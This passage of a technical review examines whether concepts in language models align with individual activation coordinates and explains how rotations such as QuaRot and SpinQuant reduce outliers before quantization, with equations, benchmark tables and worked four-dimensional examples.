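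Neither paper reports the obvious control, which is to rotate the activations randomly and repeat the analysis. Their controls used random sets of tokens, shuffled signs and untrained models. These show that the patterns depend on real categories and on training, but they don't test whether the original axes are special.

The probe results don't test whether features line up with coordinates either. Nalagatla found that the sign of the probe's weight matched the expected sign at 99.9 percent of the coordinates that scored above 0.7. But a probe separating animals from other tokens will tend to have a positive weight wherever animals have higher values, regardless of which axes are used. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which suggests that the categories are linearly separable, but they would still be linearly separable after a rotation.

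The scores of single coordinates are better evidence. Nalagatla and colleagues report that the best coordinate for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for random sets of tokens. But concepts would outscore random sets even in a random basis. Suppose tokens sharing a concept have a cosine similarity of 0.2 after subtracting the vocabulary's average, and nothing lines up with the axes. The best of 2,560 axes would then score roughly 0.74. The rest of the gap could come from alignment or from coordinates where most of the vocabulary has the same sign. A coordinate where exactly half the vocabulary is positive can't score above 0.75.

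The follow-up applied the same method to other parts of the model. The table gives the average score of the best coordinate for each concept.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention keys | Attention values | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.924 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.883 |

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the key and value matrices preserve the alignment. I think it's more likely that the method works in almost any basis. The value matrix mixes all the stream coordinates, and rotating the values within a head doesn't change the output if W_O undoes the rotation. Yet the values scored about as well as the stream. Neurons, whose axes are fixed by the nonlinearity, scored only slightly higher in two models and no higher in the third, although there were 2.4 to 5 times as many to choose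 from. Testing the values isn't a clean substitute for testing a random rotation, because Adam could also favour the values' axes.

Their toy model supports the same conclusion. It squeezes many features through a small linear layer, as in the superposition experiments of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. In one version, 41 features shared 20 dimensions, and counting signs detected all 41. In all five versions, counting signs did as well as projecting onto each feature's own direction. Nalagatla and colleagues point out that signs can therefore decode features in superposition. So we can't use good decoding to determine whether a real model uses superposition or stores its concepts along coordinates.

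They also report that the signs of two coordinates are almost independent, sharing less than 0.006 bits of information out of a possible 1. The 20-dimensional toy model came close, at about 0.006 bits, even though it averaged more than two features per dimension.

Outliers make the missing control harder to interpret. In the earlier example, two tokens have activations (20, 1, 2, −1) and (20, −1, −2, 1). Their signs agree at only one of the four coordinates, because the outlier affects only one sign. After the equal-mixing rotation, the activations become (11, 11, 10, 8) and (9, 9, 10, 12), and all four signs agree, so they no longer distinguish the tokens. Decoding could therefore get worse after a rotation even if no concept lined up with a coordinate. A fair test would subtract the average activation first, so that the shared outlier doesn't spread into every sign.

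### The case against alignment

There are too many concepts for each to have its own coordinate. Nalagatla and colleagues found 422,645 groups of related tokens in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 stream coordinates. The typical group's pattern used 44 coordinates, so the average coordinate must appear in the patterns of roughly 7,000 groups. A coordinate can help identify all of those groups, but it can't have a single readable meaning.

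They reply that concepts needn't compete for space, because d coordinates allow 3^d − 1 patterns of positive, negative and unused. That is the number of possible patterns, not the number that one activation can contain at once. If a coordinate is positive in one concept's pattern and negative in another's, no activation can fully match both.

Sparse autoencoders can learn any direction, including a single coordinate, and they sometimes find more compact features than the sign method does. In whole-document classification, the best single SAE feature averaged 89.1 percent accuracy and the best single sign pattern 83.7 percent. With 50 of each, the two methods were level. This favours learned directions when only a few features are available, but it doesn't show how those directions relate to the coordinates. Computing the kurtosis of each dictionary entry would help test this, since it would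 be far above 3 for an entry that lay along a coordinate.

Nalagatla also found that the coordinates identifying a category in one layer overlapped by only about 4 percent with those in a non-adjacent layer, which is no more than chance. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, offers a possible explanation. In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, the directions for different concepts turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A direction that lies along a single coordinate in both layers can only turn by 0, 90 or 180 degrees, so concepts that all turn by about 29 degrees can't lie along single coordinates in every layer.

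Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted halfway through their layers. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. In another experiment, Oskin chose a random basis before training and added a penalty that pushed activations to be uncorrelated along its axes. The models adopted that basis with no loss of quality on later tests. These results are good evidence that models of this size don't need their concepts to line up with the original coordinates, but they don't show which directions represent concepts in models trained without these changes.

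Models trained from different random seeds also represented concepts in nearly unrelated directions, even after Oskin aligned the directions they use for output. This is weaker evidence against concepts lining up with coordinates than it seems, because the directions would also look unrelated if each model assigned concepts to coordinates at random.

The coordinates did have some influence. Oskin compared dense rotations, which mix all the coordinates, with one that only reorders them and flips signs. Models with the dense rotations spread their activations over about 54 effective dimensions in the first half of the network. Models with the reordering used about 30, close to the ordinary model's 24, and performed equally well.

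The evidence suggests that most concepts don't lie along single coordinates of the residual stream. They may still favour some coordinates slightly, which would be unsurprising in models trained with Adam.

### Directions that are privileged by what they do

Researchers also call a direction "privileged" because of its role in the computation. The "axis" in Oskin's title is one such direction, the read-out, along which the model scores the token it is about to predict. It can involve every coordinate. Oskin found that rotating the attention values 10 degrees towards the read-out damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The difference almost disappeared when each token kept its own rotated value instead of mixing it with others. Oskin concludes that attention normally keeps its values away from the read-out so that mixing tokens doesn't blur the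 prediction.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identify a larger set of such directions. They measure how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts. They then combine the average with the matrix used to score tokens, which gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to output the token, immediately or later.

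The paper uses "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. The J-space contains concepts that the model is using but that are not in its output, such as a bug it has detected in some code. Suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but impaired its complex reasoning. These directions also interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do. Their definition doesn't refer to individual coordinates, so if one rotated the whole stream and its matrices, the directions would rotate too and have the same effects.

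## How does rotating a model remove outliers without changing its output?

Engineers rotate a trained model before rounding its numbers. Keeping the output the same takes care, because several parts of a transformer act on each coordinate separately.

### Rotating the residual stream

The learned scale γ in RMSNorm is one of these parts, but it can move into the matrix that follows. Write N(x) = x / RMS(x) for the normalization without γ. A block then reads from the stream as

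(N(x) ⊙ γ) W_in = N(x) diag(γ) W_in

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Now choose an orthogonal matrix R and replace the model's matrices as follows:

E → E R

W_in → Rᵀ diag(γ) W_in

W_out → W_out R

U → Rᵀ diag(γ) U

E holds the embeddings, and U is the matrix that computes the final token scores, including the γ of the final normalization. W_in stands for every matrix that reads from the stream, including the query, key and value matrices, and W_out for every matrix that writes to it.

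Suppose that at some point the original stream holds x and the rotated one holds xR. This is true at the start, because the embeddings are now ER. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so N(xR) = N(x)R, and the next block reads

N(xR) Rᵀ diag(γ) W_in = N(x) R Rᵀ diag(γ) W_in = N(x) diag(γ) W_in

This is exactly what the original block reads, so its attention weights and neurons are the same as before. If they produce h, the original block writes h W_out and the rotated one writes h W_out R. The rotated stream becomes

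xR + h W_out R = (x + h W_out) R

which is the original stream's new value, rotated. The argument repeats for every later block, and the Rᵀ in front of U undoes the rotation at the end. Every token gets the same score as in the original model, apart from tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this result, named it computational invariance, and used it to shrink models rather than round them. If R aligns the coordinates with the principal components of the activations, the last coordinates hardly vary and can be deleted, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Removing up to 25 percent of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way preserved 99 percent of its benchmark performance.

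The proof uses the same R everywhere, but *SliceGPT* gives each block its own. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) explain in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that this requires an extra matrix, because the running sum skips past each block and has to be converted from one basis to the next. Quantization methods usually avoid the extra matrix by using a single R for the whole stream.

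### Models with LayerNorm

With LayerNorm, the mean subtraction is still in the way. *SliceGPT* moves it to an earlier point. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by

M = I − (1/d) 1ᵀ1

where 1 is a row of d ones. The stream is a sum of embeddings and block outputs, and (a + b)M = aM + bM, so one can subtract the mean from each contribution before it enters the stream. This means replacing E with EM and each W_out with W_out M, and treating any output biases the same way.

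The stream then always has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation equals its root mean square, and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm with a γ and a β. The γ goes into W_in as before, and β becomes a constant, β W_in, that the block adds after multiplying by W_in. The stream loses its component along (1, 1, …, 1), but the LayerNorm at the start of each block would have removed that component anyway.

### The four rotations

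Rotating the stream doesn't change anything inside the blocks, where the value cache, keys and neurons also have outliers. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses four rotations, called R1 to R4.

| Rotation | What it rotates | What cancels it | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the residual stream | the matrices that read from the stream | in advance, in the weights |
| R2 | the values inside each attention head | W_O | in advance, in the weights |
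| R3 | queries and keys, after position encoding | their dot product | while the model runs |
| R4 | the neurons, at the down-projection's input | the down-projection | while the model runs |

R2 works because attention only takes weighted sums of values. Replacing W_V with W_V R2 and W_O with R2ᵀ W_O gives

Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V R2)(R2ᵀ W_O) = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

Both changes go into the stored weights, so like R1 this costs nothing when the model runs.

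R3 multiplies both the query and the key, which leaves their dot product unchanged. It generally can't be merged into W_Q and W_K, because most current models encode position after applying those weights. They rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If P_i is this operation for token i, the attention score is q P_i P_jᵀ kᵀ. Inserting R3 after the position encoding gives q P_i R3 R3ᵀ P_jᵀ kᵀ, which equals the original score because R3 R3ᵀ is the identity. Merging R3 into the weights would insert it before the position encoding and give q R3 P_i P_jᵀ R3ᵀ kᵀ, in which R3 and R3ᵀ generally don't cancel.

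R4 can't be merged into the feed-forward input matrices because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The software therefore applies R4 to the neuron activations after the nonlinearity, while the model runs. The stored down-projection, R4ᵀ W_out R1, already contains the inverse rotation, so the software doesn't have to compute it at run time.

R3 and R4 have to be fast to apply, so both are Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries are all ±1/√d. When d is a power of two, a program can apply one in d log₂ d steps by repeatedly adding and subtracting pairs of numbers. For 4,096 coordinates, that is about 49,000 steps, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for an ordinary matrix. On a laptop, Liu and colleagues measured 59 milliseconds per token for a quantized 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with R1 and R2, and 64 milliseconds with all four rotations, compared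 with 177 milliseconds for the 16-bit model.

### An example in four dimensions

Rounding x = (8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3) to 4 bits gives (8, 0, 0, 0). The largest value sets the step to 8/7, or about 1.14, and the other three round to zero because they are all smaller than half a step.

Now rotate x first, with the Hadamard matrix

H = ½ ×

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
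| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each new coordinate is half the sum of the old values, each taken with a plus or minus sign. The first is (8 + 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 4.2, and all four are (4.2, 3.4, 4.3, 4.1). The step is now 4.3/7, or about 0.61, so the values round to 7, 6, 7 and 7 steps, which is (4.3, 3.69, 4.3, 4.3).

This H is its own inverse, so multiplying by it again rotates the vector back, giving about (8.29, 0.31, −0.31, 0.31). The three small values have the correct signs, though they are all the same size. The large value, which was exact without the rotation, is now off by 0.29. The total squared error is 0.13, down from 0.50 without the rotation.

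The next matrix already contains the inverse rotation, so a real model produces the same output without a separate step to rotate back.

Rotation helps because it lowers the largest value while preserving the vector's length. If a vector has length L and d coordinates, its largest coordinate has a size of at least L/√d, and reaches this minimum only when all the coordinates have equal size. *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) uses this limit to design its rotations. In the example, L is 8.03 and the minimum is 4.02, so the Hadamard matrix came close by lowering the largest value to 4.3.

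A random rotation spreads a single outlier less evenly than a Hadamard matrix does. In 4,096 dimensions, every entry of a Hadamard matrix is 0.0156 in size, while *ButterflyQuant* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest entries of a random rotation are about 0.054.

### Scaling coordinates instead

An older way to reduce outliers is to rescale the coordinates. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao and colleagues divide each activation coordinate j by a constant s_j and multiply row j of the next matrix by the same constant. The product doesn't change, and the division can go into the γ of the preceding normalization, so it takes no extra time. They choose

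s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

where max|X_j| is the coordinate's largest value on a set of sample texts, max|W_j| is the largest weight in its row, and α sets how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights.

With α = 0.5, the usual setting, the scaled activations and weights for coordinate j both have a maximum of √(max|X_j| × max|W_j|). Suppose the largest weight in every row is 0.5, an outlier coordinate reaches 70, and an ordinary one reaches 1. Scaling turns 70 into 5.9 and 1 into 0.71, so the outlier is now 8 times as large as the ordinary coordinate instead of 70 times. But the weights are now uneven too, because the largest weights in the two rows have gone from 0.5 each to 5.9 and 0.71.

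An 8-bit grid can handle this. At 4 bits, Czakó and colleagues found that the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 become much harder to round. Scaling usually made the activations more even than rotation did, but it generally produced a higher total error. Rotation made the weights easier to round too, because it also mixes their rows.

Scaling also requires sample texts to set the scales, whereas a Hadamard rotation requires no data. Each scale is the same for every token, so a spike at a single token causes the method to shrink that coordinate across all tokens.

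### From fixed to learned rotations

According to *DFRot* (2024), QuIP was the first quantization method to use rotations, and QuIP# then replaced its general random rotations with faster Hadamard ones. Both methods rounded only the weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to activations and the key-value cache by building rotations into the whole model. It used a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips for the residual stream and applied rotations inside the blocks in much the same places as R2 to R4.

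Quantizing weights, activations and cache to 4 bits after rotation raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 5.47 to 6.10, while 4-bit SmoothQuant raised it to 83.12. The perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 3.32 to 3.79 with rotation, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 1.1 points, compared with 4.2 points for the smaller model.

Part of this result came from GPTQ, the method QuaRot uses to round weights, rather than from the rotation. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for errors in those it has. With plain rounding instead, the smaller model's perplexity was 8.37. At 8 bits, rotation and plain rounding were enough, with a perplexity of 5.50.

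Liu and colleagues found that the choice of rotation affects a model's accuracy after rounding, even though the rotated models are all equivalent before it. They tried 100 random rotations on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and after 4-bit rounding the best scored 13 points higher than the worst on a set of reasoning benchmarks. Random Hadamard matrices did better on average, but their scores still varied by 6 points.

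SpinQuant therefore learns R1 and R2 by gradient descent on the loss of the rounded model. An ordinary gradient step would turn R into a matrix that is no longer orthogonal. SpinQuant instead uses the update

R ← (I − (η/2) Y)⁻¹ (I + (η/2) Y) R

where η is a step size and Y is a matrix computed from the gradient that satisfies Yᵀ = −Y. The factor in front of R is then always orthogonal, so R remains orthogonal too. Training took 100 steps, or 13 to 30 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

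With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 64.0 on average with all four rotations, compared with 66.9 before rounding and 39.0 with SmoothQuant. With only R1 and R2, it scored 56.0. R3 and R4 matter at 4 bits because the inputs to the down-projection have some of the model's most extreme outliers, which R1 and R2 don't affect. When activations and cache had 8 bits, the score was 65.8 with or without R3 and R4.

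It is less clear how much learning the rotations adds. Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 16.2 points over random Hadamard matrices, for Mistral 7B. That figure is doubtful because their scores for the random matrices are identical to those for learned R1 and R2 alone, which looks like a copying error. For two Llama 3 models, the gain was about 2 points with everything at 4 bits.

Later methods learn rotations with less computation. ConQuR, for example, does this without using the model's loss. It scales each activation vector to length 1 and rotates it. Its target is the vector with the same signs whose d entries all have size 1/√d, the most even vector possible. An exact formula gives the rotation that brings a batch of activations closest to their targets, so ConQuR doesn't need gradient descent. It alternates between updating the targets and the rotation.

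Thrash and colleagues compared this with QuaRot, SpinQuant and two other methods that fit the rotation to activations, DFRot and DartQuant. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, with weights, activations and cache quantized to 4 bits.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 61.2 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| QuaRot | 57.5 | 60.8 | 57.6 |
| DFRot | 57.8 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
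| SpinQuant | 57.6 | 61.0 | 65.5 |
| DartQuant | 58.0 | 61.2 | 67.6 |
| ConQuR | 57.9 | 61.7 | 68.1 |

Learning the rotation added less than one point for the two smaller models but up to 10.5 points for the largest. With a fixed rotation, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models are often easier to round, but a fixed rotation can evidently still fail on a particular model.

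A good rotation can also be found without training. Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, tried ten sets of random signs, kept the best, and also rescaled the inputs to the down-projection. With the same weight rounding, this gave lower perplexity than SpinQuant on all eight models and higher average accuracy on five. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't cover the case where learning the rotation helped most.

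### Key-value caches

Rotation is especially effective for the key-value cache, where outlier coordinates in the keys can make rounding fail. When Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) rounded the caches of two Qwen3 models to 4 bits in *SAW-INT4*, average accuracy on five reasoning and coding benchmarks fell to zero. With a Hadamard rotation of each head's 128 coordinates, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.1, compared with 75.6 at 16 bits. Rotating only the keys gave 73.8, so the values apparently didn't need it. The rotation caused no measurable slowdown, because reading the cache from memory takes longer than rotating it.

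Two bits are harder, since there are only four levels. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, argue that at this precision it matters which directions the errors fall along. If rounding adds an error δ to a key, the attention score for a query q changes by q·δ. Averaged over many queries, the squared change is

mean (q·δ)² = δ C δᵀ, where C = mean qᵀq

An error along a direction that queries rarely use does little harm. OSCAR measures C on sample texts and rotates the keys onto the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions queries use, ordered from most to least. It then applies a Hadamard matrix. It treats the values similarly, accounting for how much attention each token receives.

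The table shows average accuracy on the same five benchmarks. TurboQuant is another method that rotates the cache before rounding it.

| Method | Bits per number | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 16 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| TurboQuant | 3.25 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| OSCAR | 2.28 | 69.6 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| Hadamard rotation | 2.25 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 75.1 |
| No rotation | 2.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 |

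The choice of directions probably explains only part of the gap between OSCAR and the plain Hadamard rotation. OSCAR also clips extreme values and keeps the most recent tokens and the first ones, which act as attention sinks, at 16 bits. The Hadamard version's slightly lower bit count suggests that it rounded those tokens too. The comparison may also be unfair to TurboQuant, because Zhou and colleagues ran it only once per benchmark and turned off its option to store some numbers more precisely.

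### When rotation helps little

A single outlier can be so large that spreading it doesn't help. If the small values in the earlier example are (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the rotated vector is (4.05, 3.85, 4.05, 4.05). All four values round to 7 steps, and rotating back gives (8.1, 0, 0, 0). Without the rotation, the result would be (8, 0, 0, 0). The small values are lost either way, but the rotation also makes the large one inaccurate.

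Czakó and colleagues found the same thing in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At the down-projections of the second and second-to-last layers, where some inputs exceed 1,000, the error after a Hadamard rotation was higher than with no treatment. If a token has outliers o_i and small values ε elsewhere, they show that its largest rotated value is about

(Σ_i |o_i|) / √d + |ε|

These inputs have 11,008 coordinates, so √d is about 105. Rotation spreads a single outlier of 1,000 across all the coordinates, each with a magnitude of about 9.5, which makes the 4-bit step about 1.4.

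They address this by scaling the coordinates before rotating them. With α = 0.5, each outlier o_i contributes about √(|o_i| × max|W_i| / d) to the largest value, where max|W_i| is the largest weight in its row, so the contribution grows only with the square root of the outlier. In most layers, scaling and then rotating gave the lowest error of all the treatments they tried, but they measured the error one layer at a time on a single short text.

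The improvement doesn't seem to carry over to whole models. Narita and Sato compared the combined method with QuaRot on eight models, and the combined method never had lower perplexity. This may be because the scaling moves too much of the difficulty into the weights. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2026), in *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization*, investigated this by basing the scales on a high percentile of each coordinate rather than its maximum. This reduced the error in selected layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by 11 percent, and training the scales brought the reduction to 18.5 percent.

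H can also combine several moderately large values into one outlier. It turns (8, 8, 8, 8), which has no outlier, into (16, 0, 0, 0), because all four values have the same sign and the first column of H sums them. Flipping the last sign before applying H prevents this, since H leaves (8, 8, 8, −8) unchanged.

Narita and Sato derive limits for the general case. If N coordinates have constant outliers of size at most L, a fixed Hadamard matrix can combine them into a value as large as

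N L / √d

If one first flips the sign of each coordinate at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here a small chance of failure) the largest value is at most

L √(2N ln(2d/δ) / d)

The second limit grows with √N rather than N, but this doesn't help much when there are few outliers. For d = 4,096 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the second limit is lower than the first only if N is more than 24. Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier dimensions by the *LLM.int8()* criterion, so the second limit is no improvement for that model.

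Random signs still helped in practice. QuaRot already used them for the stream, but not for the rotations it applies while the model runs. When Narita and Sato added random signs to those rotations, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 7.45 to 7.30. Choosing among several sets of signs and rescaling the down-projection inputs lowered it to 7.20, well above the unrounded model's 5.94.

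### Block formats

Newer chips support 4-bit formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scale, with 32 numbers per block in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4. An outlier makes rounding coarser only within its own block, so a rotation has less to fix. Rotating the whole vector also spreads the outlier into every block.

The grid also differs, because both formats use 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times the scale. These sizes are close together near zero and far apart at the top. If the four numbers in the worked example share a scale of 8/6, they round to (8, 0.67, −0.67, 0), so two of the small values stay nonzero even without rotation. Rotating first moves all four numbers to the top of the grid, where the gaps are widest. After rotating back, the result is (7.88, 0.72, −0.72, 0.72). Rotation therefore increases the squared error from 0.19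 to 0.33, whereas it reduced the error on the integer grid.

One example can't show how whole models behave, and rotation can still be useful with smaller blocks. Ashkboos and colleagues combined integer QuaRot with a separate scale for every 64 numbers, and perplexity in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 6.10 to 5.88. Some methods also still scale the coordinates, because a large one can set the scale for its whole block. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a method for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, applies SmoothQuant with α = 0.5 before rounding to a 4-bit floating-point format.

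## What does rounding destroy, with and without a rotation?

Rotation reduces the total rounding error and changes the kind of error that remains. In the earlier example, rounding (8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3) to 4 bits set the three small values to zero, but rounding after a rotation set none to zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested how much this difference matters in real language models.

### Three kinds of rounding error

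They split the error ε = Q(x) − x into three parts. Deadzone error comes from values that round to zero, so ε_j = −x_j. Grid error comes from the values that survive, which move to the nearest level. Clipping error occurs only if the grid deliberately stops short of the largest value. With a clipping ratio α between 0 and 1, the step is

s = α max_j |x_j| / q

and any value beyond the end of the grid drops to the highest level. With α = 0.5, the example vector becomes (4, 0.57, −0.57, 0.57). All three small values survive, but the large one loses half its size.

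The share of values in the deadzone depends on how far the largest value stands above the rest. The crest factor measures this:

crest factor = max_j |x_j| / RMS(x)

A vector's crest factor is its largest absolute value divided by its root mean square. It is 1 if all the values have the same magnitude and √d if only one of the d values is nonzero. On a 4-bit grid without clipping, the step is 1/7 of the largest magnitude, so values with a magnitude below half a step, or 1/14 of the largest, round to zero. This threshold is twice the root mean square at a crest factor of 28 and 0.27 times the root mean square at 3.8.

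Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the inputs to every linear layer in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average crest factors ranged from 7.5 to 47.2 without rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation, which is about the same as for normally distributed values. The inputs to the down-projection were the most extreme in every model. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding set 93 to 98 percent of their coordinates to zero, which removed 19 to 31 percent of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared coordinates). After a full rotation, rounding set 19 to 22 percent to zero, which removed only 0.5 percent of the energy.

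Deadzone error can cause most of the damage even at 8 bits. In *CrossQuant*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) set the deadzone values in OPT models to zero and left the rest unrounded. Accuracy fell almost as much as when they rounded every activation. They estimated that OPT models could lose about 19 percent of their values this way without harm, and Llama models only about 1 percent. After rotation, however, the share of values lost is a poor measure of damage. A rotated Llama model loses about a fifth of its values at 4 bits, but they have so little energy that deleting them causes only a minor part of the damage.

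### Rounding error compared with noise

If rounding error acted like random noise, only its size would matter. A standard approximation for the increase in a model's loss is

ΔL ≈ Σ_j F_j ε_j²

where F_j is the average squared gradient of the loss at coordinate j. The signs of the errors don't appear in this formula, so two errors of the same size at every coordinate should do equal harm.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this with two substitutes for the real error. The first is Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) with the same average squared size as the real error. The second keeps the exact size of every error but randomizes its sign. They applied each substitute to the residual stream at a single block, then measured induction (repeating the token that followed the current one earlier in the text) and retrieval (recalling the value paired with a given key) on sequences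 of random tokens. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the median model kept at 3 bits.

| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| Same errors with random signs | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| Rounding after a rotation | 98.0% | 69.4% |

Rounding errors did far more harm than their size alone would predict, and randomizing their signs removed most of the excess. The signs matter because values in the deadzone round to zero, so each error has the opposite sign to its value. Suppose a layer reads a direction with a weight of 1/√1000 on each of 1,000 coordinates, and every coordinate has a value of 0.1. Without rounding, the layer reads 1,000 × 0.1/√1000, or about 3.16. If all the values fall in the deadzone, it reads 0. If errors of the same size have random signs, they mostly cancel,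 and the layer typically reads within about 0.1 of 3.16.

The next experiments rounded the input to every linear layer. Without rotation, the models were unusable at 4 bits, so the table compares unrotated models at 6 bits with fully rotated ones at 4 bits. Each number is the damage from a substitute error divided by the damage from the real error, so 1 means equal damage.

| Model | Deadzone only, induction | Gaussian noise, induction | Deadzone only, retrieval | Gaussian noise, retrieval |
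|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, unrotated | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unrotated | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rotated | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rotated | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, rotated | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, rotated | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

For induction, noise did about half as much damage as the actual rounding error without rotation, and about the same amount with it. The pattern is much less clear for retrieval. Noise did 0.59 times as much damage as rounding error in Llama, with or without rotation, and in the unrotated Qwen model it did as much damage as rounding error. The evidence that unrotated rounding is especially bad for retrieval therefore comes mainly from the single-block experiment. Tests on real documents give some support, since at equal perplexity two of four models recalled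 less from the text without rotation than with it, though one of those differences was borderline.

Stochastic rounding is another way to test whether the size of the rounding error is what matters after a rotation. It rounds up or down at random, so that the average error is zero. A value of 0.3 steps becomes 0 70 percent of the time and becomes 1 otherwise. This removes the systematic shrinking of small values but roughly doubles the average squared error. In every rotated model tested, stochastic rounding did worse than ordinary rounding on both skills and on perplexity.

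### What the small values contain

The clearest evidence that small values matter comes from the unrotated models at 4 bits. Deleting only the deadzone values damaged induction and retrieval as much as rounding everything did. The models no longer worked even though all the other values, including the outliers, were exact, so much of the information a model uses must be in the many small values.

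"Small" here means small compared with the largest value in the same vector. In a vector with a crest factor of 28, nearly every ordinary value is small. The experiment doesn't show that the large values are unimportant. Removing massive activations also breaks a model, even though they hardly vary from text to text.

Deleting 95 percent of the coordinates also doesn't show whether features lie along single coordinates, since it would destroy them either way. Randomizing the signs of the errors is slightly more informative. In the deadzone, it leaves a value at zero half the time and doubles it the other half. If a layer adds up many small values, its output would change little, while a feature stored at one coordinate would either vanish or double. Induction largely survived, which suggests that the model pools many coordinates, but a model that stores features separately might also perform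 better after losing half of them than after losing all of them.

### Rare facts are the first to go

Even with a full rotation and a well-chosen clipping ratio, rounding removes knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which they had to answer from memory. Rounding activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 6 to 16 percent and lowered accuracy by 10 to 23 percent. Rounding the weights to 4 bits as well, with GPTQ, increased Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy loss on TriviaQA from 5.9 to 13.3 points but raised its perplexity only from 8.36 to 8.74.

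Perplexity still ranked the methods well. In 33 of 34 comparisons within a model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more answers. But the ranking can fail when the kinds of error differ. An unrotated Qwen3-1.7B at 6 bits had a perplexity of 14.98 and lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA, while a rotated version at 4 bits, with heavy clipping, had a perplexity of 14.19 and lost 11.7. The other three models showed no such gap.

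The lost facts were mostly obscure. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured obscurity by counting how many of the other three models could answer each question before rounding. Models lost 43 to 51 percent of their correct answers to questions that none of the others could answer. They lost only 6 to 9 percent on questions that all the others could answer, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19 percent. The difference remained among questions that a model had answered with equal confidence.

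Rare facts are vulnerable to noise as well. In the rotated Llama 3.2 3B, without clipping, rounding removed 227 of 777 correct answers, and the same errors with random signs removed 242. Gaussian noise removed 506, even though perplexity was about the same. Randomizing the signs preserves the size of each error and Gaussian noise doesn't, so the sizes must matter. Sathyanarayanan and Xu attribute the difference to how the error is spread over coordinates. But they say in one place that the noise was matched to each token and in another that it was matched to each coordinate, so the spread over tokens could be responsible instead.

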